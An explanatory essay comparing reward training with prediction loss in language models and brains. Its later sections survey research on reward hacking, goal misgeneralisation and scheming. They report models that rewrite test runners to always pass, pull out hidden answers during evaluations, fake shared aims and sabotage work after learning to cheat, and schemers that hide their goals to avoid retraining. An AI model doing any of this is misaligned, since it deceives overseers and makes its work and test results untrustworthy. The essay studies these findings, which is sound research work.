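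In a typical method, the model tries the same problem several times. Suppose it makes eight attempts and two are right, so the average reward is 0.25. The program raises the probability of every token in the two successful attempts, in proportion to 1 − 0.25, and lowers the probability of every token in the other six, in proportion to 0.25. A widely used version, GRPO, also divides these amounts by the standard deviation of the rewards. If all eight attempts fail, the model learns nothing from the problem. If an attempt succeeds after a pointless detour, the detour gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

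Developers were still using both preferences and checkable answers in 2026. Checkable answers suit tasks with a definite result, but developers need someone's preferences, or a model that imitates them, to judge qualities such as the tone of a letter or the tact of advice.

### The same direction, but a smaller step

In the kettle example, the model gave the true token, "stove", a probability p of 0.245. Suppose the developers ignore the loss, let the model pick a token according to its probabilities, and give it a reward of 1 for "stove" and 0 for anything else. The average reward is then p. The logarithm of p changes 1/p times as fast as p itself, so

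gradient of average reward = p × gradient of log p

The loss is −log p, so lowering the loss and raising the reward move every parameter in the same direction and differ only in the size of the step. Lowering the loss changes the scores of "table", "stove" and "moon" in proportion to −0.665, 0.755 and −0.090. Raising the reward changes them in proportion to −0.163, 0.185 and −0.022, about a quarter as much. If p were 0.001, the step from the reward would be 1,000 times smaller than the step from the loss.

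This is because the model has to find the right token by itself. When it picks "stove", the program makes the same correction as it would with the loss. When it picks anything else, the reward is zero and nothing changes. A model that picks the right token once in 1,000 attempts therefore gets the correction only that often, whereas with the loss it gets the correction every time, because the text supplies the token.

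Developers pretrain a model before training it with rewards because a model acting at random would rarely earn one. A model that chose at random from the K2 vocabulary would earn a reward about once in 250,000 attempts. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a 2025 interview that his early project there tried to train an agent to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse, but an agent pressing keys at random almost never earned a reward. Developers now start such agents from a language model.

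For a single prediction, training on the loss and training on the reward move the model in the same direction and differ only in step size. Training combines many predictions, so these sizes affect the overall direction. *RL2ML* (2026) expresses the difference as a weight on each improvement in the chance of success, p. The weight is 1 for reward and 1/p for loss. Suppose a model's chance of solving one problem rises from 0.001 to 0.011, and its chance of solving another rises from 0.50 to 0.51. Both improvements add the same amount to the average reward, but the first lowers the loss by 2.4 and the second by only 0.02.

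For a reasoning problem, p is the chance of reaching the right answer by any line of reasoning. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because there are too many possible lines of reasoning. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that developers can get closer to the loss anyway, by averaging the corrections over the successful attempts only instead of over all of them. The more attempts the model makes at each problem, the closer the weights come to those of the loss:

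| Chance of success | Weight with ordinary reward | Weight with this method, 16 attempts | Weight with loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 15.9 | 1,000 |

The paper reports that this worked at least as well as standard methods in every setting it tested, and used repeated attempts up to 20 times more efficiently than GRPO.

An earlier method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, shows the connection between reward and loss even more clearly. As *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) explains, developers discard the model's wrong answers and train it to predict the tokens of the right ones with the ordinary loss. Training by reward and training by loss can therefore use the same mechanism inside the network, though they differ in where the examples come from and how much the model can learn from each one.

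### When the right answer varies

Loss and reward favour different behaviour when the same question has different answers on different occasions. If "yes" is right 70 per cent of the time and "no" the rest, a model that says "yes" with probability q has an average reward of 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest when q is 1. The average loss is lowest when q is 0.7, because the logarithm is a proper scoring rule.

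| Probability of "yes" | Average loss | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.70 |

Training on reward alone would therefore remove the information that "no" is right 30 per cent of the time. Something like this seems to happen in practice. OpenAI reported in 2023 that before post-training, GPT-4's probabilities on exam questions closely matched how often it was right, but less closely afterwards.

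When people have to predict which of two lights will come on next, and one comes on 70 per cent of the time, many choose that light about 70 per cent of the time, although they would be right more often if they always chose it. A model that had minimised the loss and sampled its answers from its probabilities would do the same. But people may guess this way because they are looking for a pattern in the sequence. David Shanks, Richard Tunney and John McCarthy found in 2002 that with large payments, regular feedback and long practice, many people learned to choose the likelier option nearly every time.

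Developers usually keep reward training from going to the extreme by adding a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The penalty is the relative entropy between the new and old probabilities, multiplied by a weight. The best policy then has a simple form:

new probability = old probability × exp(average reward / weight), divided by the total over all answers

Suppose the old model says "yes" with probability 0.7 and the weight is 0.2. The multiplier is exp(0.7/0.2), or 33.1, for "yes" and exp(0.3/0.2), or 4.5, for "no". Multiplying each old probability by its multiplier and dividing by the total gives "yes" a new probability of 0.945. With a weight of 1, the new probability would be 0.78, and it approaches 1 as the weight approaches zero.

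Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley pointed out in 2022 that this has the form of Bayes' rule, with the old model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. If the old model would never give an answer, that answer's probability stays at zero, however high its reward.

The formula can also be rearranged to calculate the difference in reward between two answers from their old and new probabilities. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues used this to train a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, by lowering an ordinary logarithmic loss. Their method needs no separate reward model, and the language model doesn't have to write any answers during training. Part of what developers call learning from preferences is therefore loss minimisation on labelled examples.

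In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues argue that grading answers as right or wrong also teaches models to guess. If a model hasn't learned a person's birthday, a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while "I don't know" scores nothing. Most of the tests developers try to do well on are graded this way. The paper proposes telling the model the penalty for a mistake in advance. If the model should answer only when its confidence is above 90 per cent, a right answer should earn 1 point and a wrong one should lose 9. A model that is 70 per cent confident then expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 9, or −2 points, and does better to abstain. The argument that grading rewards guessing is convincing, but it doesn't show how much of a model's overconfidence comes from grading, and pretraining already teaches a model to produce plausible dates.

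### Rewards in pretraining

In 2025 several teams tried using rewards in pretraining. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* has the model reason about a passage before it predicts the next token, and rewards a correct prediction. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) at Tencent applied a similar method to longer stretches of text in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*.

Most points in a text have several reasonable continuations, so an all-or-nothing reward for the next token favours always choosing the most common one. *RLP* (2025) avoids this by scoring reasoning by how much it raises the model's probability for the true token. If a line of reasoning about kettles raised the probability of "stove" from 0.245 to 0.6, its reward would be ln 0.6 − ln 0.245, or 0.90, which is exactly the amount by which the reasoning lowers the loss. Every token in the text can supply a reward, even when the model's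 first choice would have been wrong. The paper reports that using this method in the last phase of pretraining raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score on eight mathematics and science tests by 19 per cent. That is a promising result for a small model, but it doesn't show that rewards could replace prediction loss from the beginning, when the model can't yet reason.

### Dopamine and errors about reward

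The best-known evidence that brains learn from reward errors concerns dopamine. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys with a method from computer science called temporal-difference learning. This method calculates an error at every moment:

error = reward now + reward expected from here on − reward expected a moment ago

Suppose a light comes on shortly before a monkey gets a drop of juice worth 1. At first the monkey expects nothing, so the juice produces an error of 1. Once the monkey has learned what the light means, the light raises its expectation from 0 to 1, and the error of 1 occurs at the light. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 1, or 0. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1, or −1. The dopamine neurons followed this pattern. They fired more than usual at unexpected juice, then at the light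 instead, and less than usual at the moment expected juice failed to arrive.

Temporal-difference learning extends the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which has no representation of time within a trial. An error about reward is a single number, positive if things went better than expected and negative if they went worse, whereas an error about words has an entry for every word the listener might have heard. A listener who expects "table" and hears "stove" is no better or worse off, so the reward error is about zero, while the prediction loss is 1.41. Correcting the expectation requires knowing that the word was "stove", which a single number can't convey.

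The contrast doesn't fully hold in the brain. In 2017 Yuji Takahashi and colleagues found that dopamine neurons in rats also responded when a reward changed flavour without becoming better or worse. Some dopamine signals may therefore carry information about what happened, as well as how good it was.

Children get rewards for speaking, such as milk after asking for it. These could teach a child which words are useful, but little about grammar, because "want milk" works as well as a full sentence. Parents' approval isn't a much better guide to grammar, since Brown and Hanlon found that it depended mainly on whether what the child said was true.

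### Prediction and feedback in people

*Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared prediction and feedback in people learning a language. The participants, 102 Mandarin-speaking adults, learned Brocanto2, an invented language with 13 words for describing moves in a board game. For seven days they heard phrases and sentences while looking at the matching pieces or moves, judged whether each was grammatical, and saw a tick or a cross as feedback. The researchers scanned their brains on the first day and gave them new sentences on the last.

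The researchers also trained small networks of about 15 million parameters on the language. One learned to predict the next token, another to judge whether a sentence was grammatical, and a third to do both. To compare a network with a brain, they checked whether pairs of sentences that the network represented more differently also produced more different brain responses.

The prediction network matched the brain best, even though the participants' task was to judge sentences and learn from corrections. The share of the brain data that it alone explained was larger than any other network's, and it did significantly better than the others in eight of 12 brain networks. This is some evidence that people pick up the predictable structure of a language while attending to something else. But Antonello and Huth's objection to earlier studies applies here too, since the match might reflect generally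 useful features rather than prediction itself. Yang and colleagues accept that their results don't show that prediction is necessary for learning a language.

The researchers trained their feedback network with a loss on labelled sentences, not with rewards in the usual sense, because when there are only two possible answers, a cross after "grammatical" reveals that the right answer was "ungrammatical". They trained another network on rewards alone. It averaged 96 per cent accuracy at its best over ten runs, but its representations did not significantly match the brain. Two networks can evidently do the same task well and represent the sentences differently. The result is evidence against this particular method as a model of the learners, but rewards may still help people learn languages in some other way.

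The feedback network seemed more useful for predicting which people would do well. A model based on each person's early answers made predictions that correlated at 0.27 with final test scores. Adding brain activity related to the feedback network raised the correlation to 0.43, while adding activity related to the prediction network brought no significant improvement. This part of the result looks fragile because the difference between the two kinds of brain activity only just reached statistical significance, and a simpler analysis gave them almost equal correlations, 0.27 and 0.26. The brain areas that matched the feedback network also varied greatly when the researchers retrained it from different random starting points.

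### Rewards for curiosity

A learner can also receive a reward for encountering something it failed to predict. Tinker, Doya and Tani tested this at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). Their simulated robot, which looked like a small truck crane, had to obey commands such as "push forward red pillar". Six verbs, six colours and five objects gave 180 possible commands, and they trained the robot on only 60.

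One part of the robot's network learned to predict what the robot would see, feel and hear next, and another part learned to choose its movements. The robot earned rewards for obeying a command, for varying its movements, and for observations that greatly changed the network's internal estimate of the situation. Training the predictor reduced this same measure of change, while the reward led the robot towards situations that increased it. In ordinary pretraining, by contrast, a language model has no influence over which text comes next.

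After 60,000 rounds of training, robots with the curiosity reward succeeded on 85.1 per cent of the commands they had never practised, compared with 41 per cent for robots without it. The robots without it reached 80.8 per cent after another 60,000 rounds, so they eventually generalised almost as well but learned more slowly. A simulated tutor told all the robots what they had just done, even when it wasn't what the command had asked for, and a child doesn't always get that help.

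In another experiment, the researchers made some commands exceptions, which required a different action from the one named. According to the news publisher Herald Corp, nine of ten robots did fairly well on these at first, then worse, then better again. After 30,000 rounds the network represented "look at the magenta pillar" much like other commands to look, and by 60,000 it had grouped it with commands to approach, as the exception required. Children similarly go from "went" to "goed" and back. The results for Rubruck's bugs resembled this pattern less closely, because neither people nor networks got the exceptions right at first in that study. But the robots' final success on the exceptions averaged only 51 per cent and ranged from 5 to 90 per cent. Tinker and colleagues also stress that their robots started without the months of physical and social experience that infants have before they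 understand sentences.

### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, who helped develop temporal-difference learning, thinks that language models start from the wrong kind of learning. His two main reasons, given in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*), were that predicting text has no goal and that nothing in nature learns from examples of the right behaviour.

Sutton holds that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and that a goal must concern the world outside the system. When Patel suggested that a language model's goal was to predict the next token, Sutton replied, "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them." He argued that without a goal there is no right thing to say, so nothing can count as knowing what to say. Reinforcement learning defines the right action as the one that brings reward.

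Sutton is right that a prediction loss isn't a goal, but pretraining can still have a standard of correctness. He accepts that a learner can predict what will happen and then check, and in pretraining the next token provides such a check. He objects that the token represents what the model should say, not what the world will do in response. This fairly describes a chat program in use, which writes the tokens itself and doesn't change its parameters if the user's reply is unexpected. It is less convincing for pretraining, where somebody else wrote the text. A child who expects her father to say "stove" is also predicting an event in the world, and can find out whether she was right.

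Sutton's claim about nature concerns behaviour. His examples are infants, who wave their arms and move their eyes without anyone supplying the correct movements, and squirrels, which learn without going to school. He regards imitation and schooling as a thin layer on top of prediction and trial and error. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) agrees that animals don't learn from labelled actions. An animal may watch another do something, but nobody controls its muscles to show it how. He compares human learning from a demonstration to giving a model a problem and someone's worked solution, then rewarding the model when its own attempt succeeds.

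Karpathy rejects animals as evidence of how much a system could learn from reward alone. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within minutes because evolution has provided most of the ability. It could never learn that fast by trying random movements. He calls pretraining "our crappy evolution", a practical way to give a network a useful starting point. This analogy has the same problem as Buckman's comparison, since pretraining also supplies facts that no genome contains. Karpathy told Patel he would like to strip out much of this knowledge and keep the general abilities. He also doubts that people use reinforcement learning much for thinking, as opposed to simple physical skills such as throwing a ball through a hoop.

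Rothschild replies that reward learning often contains supervised learning. In temporal-difference learning, the learner predicts how much reward will follow, and later experience supplies the target for that prediction. If dopamine signals the error in the prediction, as the work of Schultz and others suggests, then brains make small corrections towards a target without anyone supplying labels. This is a good answer to the broad claim that supervised learning doesn't occur in nature. But the target is an amount of reward, not an action, so the reply doesn't answer Sutton's narrower claim about examples of desired behaviour.

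Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have since founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton concedes that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

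## Whether a trained system pursues what it was scored on, from 2022

Sutton objected that predicting text gives a learner no goal. When a system is trained by reward, every update makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely, but it doesn't follow that getting a high score is the finished system's goal.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues had already pointed out that training adjusts every system to do well by some measure, but that the finished system may not itself search for ways to bring about an outcome. They called the training procedure the base optimiser, and a trained network that runs its own search a mesa-optimiser. A mesa-optimiser's objective could differ from the training objective, and they called the problem of making the two match inner alignment.

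### Reward as a cause and reward as an aim

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, published in July 2022, Alex Turner imagines a trainer who presses a reward button whenever an AI puts rubbish in a bin. When the reward arrives, the network has been processing the rubbish and the bin, so the update strengthens the computations that connect them. The AI may later learn that the button causes these updates, but it has no obvious reason to press it, because training hasn't strengthened any computations aimed at pressing it. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because it sounds much less like something to want.

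He counts an agent as pursuing reward if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward.

Turner argues that selecting for agents that earn high rewards need not produce agents that want rewards. Evolution selected for the spread of genes, yet few people try to have as many descendants as possible. He adds that selecting for reward also selects for whatever is correlated with it. If an AI earns a reward exactly when it reaches a red object, an agent that wants reward and an agent that wants red objects get the same score. The score alone therefore can't determine which agent training produces, just as the loss alone can't determine which of two grammatical rules a model learns when both fit the same sentences.

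Textbooks contain proofs that some learning methods eventually find the behaviour with the highest possible reward, but these proofs generally assume that the learner keeps trying every action in every situation. Turner points out that cocaine may be extremely rewarding, but the brain's learning mechanism doesn't force someone who has never tried it to cross the world to get it.

This is a convincing case against the idea that reward is a trained system's aim by definition, but it gives less evidence about how often reward becomes the aim in practice. Before reinforcement learning starts, a language model has already been trained on text about rewards, tests and graders. If it reasons about what the grader will check and then succeeds, the update can strengthen that reasoning too. Turner had said in the essay that he hadn't analysed pretrained models, and in 2025 he conceded that their knowledge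 of reward made reward-seeking more likely than he had thought. He still didn't expect ordinary training to produce a system that mainly pursued the reward signal.

Part of the disagreement may be about wording. Turner recounts a dispute with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who had said in a talk that reinforcement learning trains systems to maximise reward. A reader suggested that Bengio might have meant only that the training procedure searches for behaviour that gets a high reward, which nobody denies. Turner thought Bengio was also making a claim about what the trained systems would do in new situations, and that claim needs evidence.

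### Which motives would survive training

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris gave a more general answer in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* in December 2025. They treat a motive as a pattern in the network that favours actions predicted to lead to a certain outcome. A motive gains influence if those actions cause training to strengthen it.

Suppose developers reward a coding agent for each test its program passes, and some of the tests contain mistakes. An agent that only wants to write correct code loses points on the faulty tests. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motive that need not lose any:

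| Motive | Why it scores well | Likely response to an open offer of high reward for harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The agent wants the score itself | Accept |
| Scheming | The agent wants something else later, and scores well to keep its influence until then | Refuse, so that developers still release it |
| A mixture of narrow motives and habits | Each one earns reward in its own kind of task | Depends on the habits |

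Habits, reward-seeking and scheming can all produce the same behaviour in training, so other considerations have to decide between them. Habits take little computation, and many may already be present after pretraining. Reward-seeking is simple, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) calls it a natural hypothesis because it requires no reasoning about a further purpose. Many possible goals could lead to scheming, because an agent with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to score well. One reader objected that counting possible goals proves nothing without an account of which goals networks tend to learn, and this seems right.

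The variety of training tasks may also matter. *Physics of RL* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that more varied reward training makes reward-seeking more likely, even if it is rare at the start. As an illustration of how this could happen, suppose a general tendency to think about the grader starts with a strength of 0.001 and each task-specific habit with 0.1, and every success strengthens whatever contributed to it by 10 per cent. After 100 successes at one kind of task, both have grown by the same factor, so the habit is still 100 times as strong. If the 100 successes are spread evenly over 50 kinds of task, each habit contributes to only two of them and grows to 0.12, while the general tendency contributes to all 100 and grows to 13.8. Real networks won't follow this arithmetic exactly, but developers do train their models on increasingly varied tasks.

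Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect training to find the highest-scoring motives reliably. Training can't reward a cheat that a model never tries, and many models finish training without having tried cheats that would have raised their scores. Developers also retrain models whose test results they dislike, which works against open reward-seeking but might favour a schemer that hides its aims. In a later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen says that the behavioral selection model leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motives. The model is a way of organising guesses and doesn't show what motives any existing system has.

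### Why a predictor doesn't try to make text predictable

Turner notes in passing that a loss, like a reward, changes a network without becoming its goal. This is even clearer for a loss than for a reward. A pretrained model whose goal was a low loss might try to steer conversations towards text that is easy to predict, but pretraining does not push it to do this.

Suppose that in some training text, 80 per cent of writers ask a friend "What did you dream about?" and 20 per cent ask "Did you sleep well?" The reply to the first question can begin with any of 1,000 equally likely words, so even a perfect predictor has a loss of 6.91 on its first word. The reply to the second is "yes" 70 per cent of the time and "no" the rest, for a loss of 0.61. In pretraining, the writer has already chosen the question and the model's predictions can't change it. The loss is therefore lowest when the model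 gives the two questions their true probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, even though the more common one leads to much harder text. A model that favoured easy text would give the second question too high a probability, which would raise its loss.

Training by backpropagation strengthens computations at one word that help the network predict later words, which is how induction heads can form. These computations affect how the network processes the text, but not what the text contains.

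Training would favour predictable text only if the model's output influenced what came next, the score included that later text, and the updates credited the earlier output for the later score. Developers could arrange this by letting the model choose the question, collecting a real reply, and rewarding the model with the negative of its loss on that reply. The question about sleep would then receive an average reward of −0.61 and the question about dreams −6.91, so training would push the model towards asking about sleep almost every time.

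Even then, the model might have learned only a habit of asking yes-or-no questions. To find out, researchers would have to test it with people who answer such questions unpredictably and see whether it switched to something else.

Cursor's autocomplete model came closer to meeting the conditions, because a suggestion can change what a programmer writes next. Training could teach the model to steer programmers towards code that is easy to complete only if a suggestion got credit for later acceptances as well as its own.

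### Agents that learned a stand-in

The first clear experiments on learned aims used video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which the player avoids monsters and obstacles and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong outcome.

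Similar results appeared in mazes. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner still went there when the cheese was somewhere else. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time.

In a third game, the agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to pick up keys it could never use. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures in a corner of the screen that showed the keys it already held.

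These agents weren't pursuing the score, because they passed up points that were easy to get. It is harder to tell whether they had a different goal or only a habit. Langosco and colleagues propose calculating whether an agent's path is better explained by steering towards some outcome or by following fixed reactions. In a simple grid, they calculated a 0.9999 probability of steering for an agent that headed for its target's old location, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and got lost from a new starting point. The calculation is impractical for anything as complicated as CoinRun.

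One CoinRun result looks more like a habit than the pursuit of a goal, because the two parts of the agent did not share a single aim. One part chose the agent's actions, and the other, called a critic, estimated how much reward would follow. The critic's estimate was highest beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, moving away from the place the critic rated highest.

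Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. Rohin Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level could handle coins placed anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent using a different algorithm learned to go for the coin after further experience of the changed levels, without new information about rewards. The goal an agent learns therefore depends a lot on which possibilities its training distinguishes. The game agents had no concept of reward or of being trained, so they are weak evidence about what a language model might pursue.

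### Models that cheat

In reward hacking, the system scores well but fails at what the developers wanted, whereas in goal misgeneralisation it scores badly because its aim no longer matches the score. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), call a score unhackable if raising it on average can never make the true result worse. The number of tests a program passes is hackable by this definition, because a program that attempts the task might pass eight tests out of ten and work for most users, while one that only prints the expected answers would pass all ten without working for any of them. They show that scores that leave out part of what matters can usually be hacked.

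Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to sabotage work, cooperate with people who had harmful plans, and pretend to share its developers' aims. They had first trained the model on documents that described ways to cheat, and then rewarded it on coding tasks that Anthropic used to train its real models. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, prevented much of the wider misbehaviour.

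These effects are worrying, but the later misbehaviour didn't generally earn a high score, so it isn't evidence that the model was pursuing one. The model may instead have learned to imitate a dishonest character, because people who cheat in the text it learned from are often dishonest in other ways. Jan Betley and colleagues had found a similar spread of misbehaviour in 2025 after training models on examples of insecure code, without using rewards.

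In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), Yudelson and Ivanov left out the documents. They rewarded two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied coding tasks that could be cheated, and let them discover the cheats themselves. The models learned many cheats, such as saving data in a separate file and returning a short piece of text in its place when asked for a program to compress the data. GPT-OSS also replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success, and it often wrote "let's cheat" first.

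Both models also cheated more in new settings, but unevenly. In one maze, a model could have found the file containing the scoring rule. It seldom looked, but when it did, it exploited the rule. Six tests found almost no sabotage or similar misbehaviour caused by training. Yudelson and Ivanov then added instructions that condemned cheating in the strongest terms, to see whether breaking them would make GPT-OSS behave worse in other ways. Cheating fell briefly and then recovered, with no wider effects.

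They conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks and a mild preference for using them. A model with a general drive for reward should have searched for weaknesses in every setting. This reading is reasonable, though nearly all the training tasks were in software, and longer training might have produced something more general.

Cheating has also made it difficult to measure what models can do. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consisted of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR estimates how long a task, measured by the time people need, a model can complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one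 task it extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | beyond what the test can measure |

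METR considers none of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. Looking for hidden answers resembles pursuit of a score, but the model could instead be repeating tricks that had worked in training, or it could have a tendency to finish a task by any means. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. In August 2026, METR reported on another group of AI agents that had become preoccupied with how an evaluation's scorer worked.

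*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test. The researchers trained models on invented documents to change their beliefs about the grader, so that its supposed preferences conflicted with those of users or developers. They then measured how far each model's behaviour moved towards what the grader supposedly preferred. This shift generally increased over the course of reward training. In GPT-OSS 120b, it averaged 33 per cent before the researchers trained the model to cheat and 86 per cent afterwards.

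A fixed set of coding tricks can't easily explain this, because the behaviour followed what the model had come to believe about the grader. This result is the best evidence so far that reward training can create something like a goal of satisfying the grader. Still, the 86 per cent comes from a model the researchers had deliberately trained to cheat. A goal of satisfying the grader also differs from a goal of obtaining the reward signal itself, just as a student can write what the examiner likes without wanting to alter the marks. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic trained models on a series of increasingly serious cheats, then gave them a chance to rewrite their own reward. The models did so in well under 1 per cent of attempts.

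### Wanting, liking and being rewarded

People seem to be a partial exception to Turner's argument. He admits that most people would probably choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. But pleasure may not be the signal that trains the brain.

Kent Berridge and his colleagues have shown that an animal can want something without liking it, and the reverse. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of their brains no longer sought food and would have starved without tube feeding. They still licked their lips as normal rats do when researchers put sugar in their mouths. In other experiments, stimulating part of the brain made rats eat more without showing any more signs of pleasure. Berridge and Terry Robinson explain addiction in a similar way, as craving that grows while the pleasure from the drug doesn't.

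"Reward" can mean a signal that changes what an animal learns, a pull towards something, or a pleasure. In language model training it means only the first. Nothing known in the model corresponds to liking, and any pull must come from the parameters that training produced. An animal's wants can also change without new learning. In 2013, Berridge and his colleague Mike Robinson reported on rats that had learned to shrink from a lever that signalled a squirt of unpleasantly salty water. The first time the rats were short of salt, they ran to the lever and nibbled it before tasting the water again. A finished model, by contrast, would behave exactly as before if developers changed the scoring rule after training, unless somebody told it about the change.

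*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) applies psychologists' usual measures of motivation to language models. The study asked models to rate their motivation before and after a task, measured their effort, and let them choose between tasks. Such tests can show whether a model's reports match its choices, but they can't easily show that anything like wanting causes both, because a network trained on people's writing learns how motivated people talk and act.

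Rewarding people for an activity can make them less interested in it. In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett studied nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. A week or two later, when no prizes were offered, the children who had expected the certificate spent about 9 per cent of their free play drawing, compared with 18 per cent for the surprised children and 17 per cent for those who got nothing.

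If a prize strengthened whatever came before it, both groups of prizewinners should have drawn more. The usual explanation is that children who had agreed to draw for a prize came to see the prize as their reason for drawing. Inoculation prompting is loosely similar, because the same reward had different later effects depending on how the learner had been led to see the behaviour. But the children knew about the prize and could remember it, whereas a reward affects a model only by changing its parameters. The standard update also makes a rewarded action more likely in the same situation, so there is no obvious way for a reward to discourage the behaviour. In people, the effect depends on the kind of reward. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan reviewed 128 experiments in 1999 and found that expected prizes tended to reduce later interest, while praise tended to increase it.

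Langosco and colleagues and Turner both compare training to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people mostly care about food, love and other things that used to go along with having descendants. This shows that selecting for one thing can produce a creature that wants another, but it is a poor guide to how often that will happen in language models. Our ancestors could not have aimed at spreading their genes because they had no idea what genes were, whereas language models have the idea of a reward before anyone rewards them. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* makes a similar point about ideas such as honesty and helpfulness, which pretraining also supplies early and which may therefore shape what a model comes to want. Knowing what honesty means doesn't make a model honest, but it gives reward training an existing idea to strengthen,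 which evolution never had.

*Two notions of a goal* (2025) argues that evolution is the wrong comparison, because people are born with very few specific targets, such as suckling, and learn the rest from feedback during their lives. On this view, a person's own experience is the better comparison for reward training. That comparison is also imperfect, because people keep learning while they act, whereas most models stop learning once training ends.

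Human aims also have limits that a trained agent's may lack. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* points out that natural selection made people care a lot about getting enough to eat, but hunger is now relatively cheap to satisfy. The agent in the game of keys and chests had no equivalent of being full, and kept collecting keys after it had more than it could use.

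## Models trained on as much language as a child hears, from 2023

By 2023, language models could write fluently about almost anything, but only after training on far more text than a person could read or hear in a lifetime. Young children hear roughly 10 million to 100 million words while learning to talk. According to Feng, Tan and Frank's *Baby Scale* (2026), developers often train models on 1 trillion to 10 trillion words, which is 10,000 to a million times as many. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* (2025) estimates that a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years.

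Researchers call this the data gap. If a network trained by gradient descent needs that much text, either children learn in a different way or something about their situation makes the task easier. The most direct test is to train a network on only as much language as a child hears.

### Why children might need less

Part of the gap arises because large models learn to do things that three-year-olds can't, such as writing computer programs and summarising contracts. In 2021 Philip Huebner and colleagues trained a small network, BabyBERTa, on 5 million words of speech to children. It did about as well on a test of simple grammar as a standard model trained on about 30 billion words. They had written the test with words that children know, which favoured their model, but the result suggests that basic grammar needs much less text than everything else a large model learns.

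Children also see and touch the things people talk about. Sight helps them learn words, but it isn't essential. In 2024 Erin Campbell, Robyn Casillas and Elika Bergelson compared the vocabularies of 40 blind children with those of several thousand sighted ones. The blind children varied a lot, but on average they were about half a year behind. That is a real delay for a toddler, but it is tiny compared with a gap of 10,000 times or more.

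Interaction may matter more, at least for some kinds of learning. In 2003 Patricia Kuhl, Feng-Ming Tsao and Huei-Mei Liu had Mandarin speakers read to and play with nine-month-old American infants in 12 short sessions. Afterwards the infants could tell apart two Mandarin sounds that infants learning only English tend to confuse. Infants who got the same material from video or audio recordings showed no benefit. Like the infants given recordings, a language model in pretraining receives language without interacting with a speaker.

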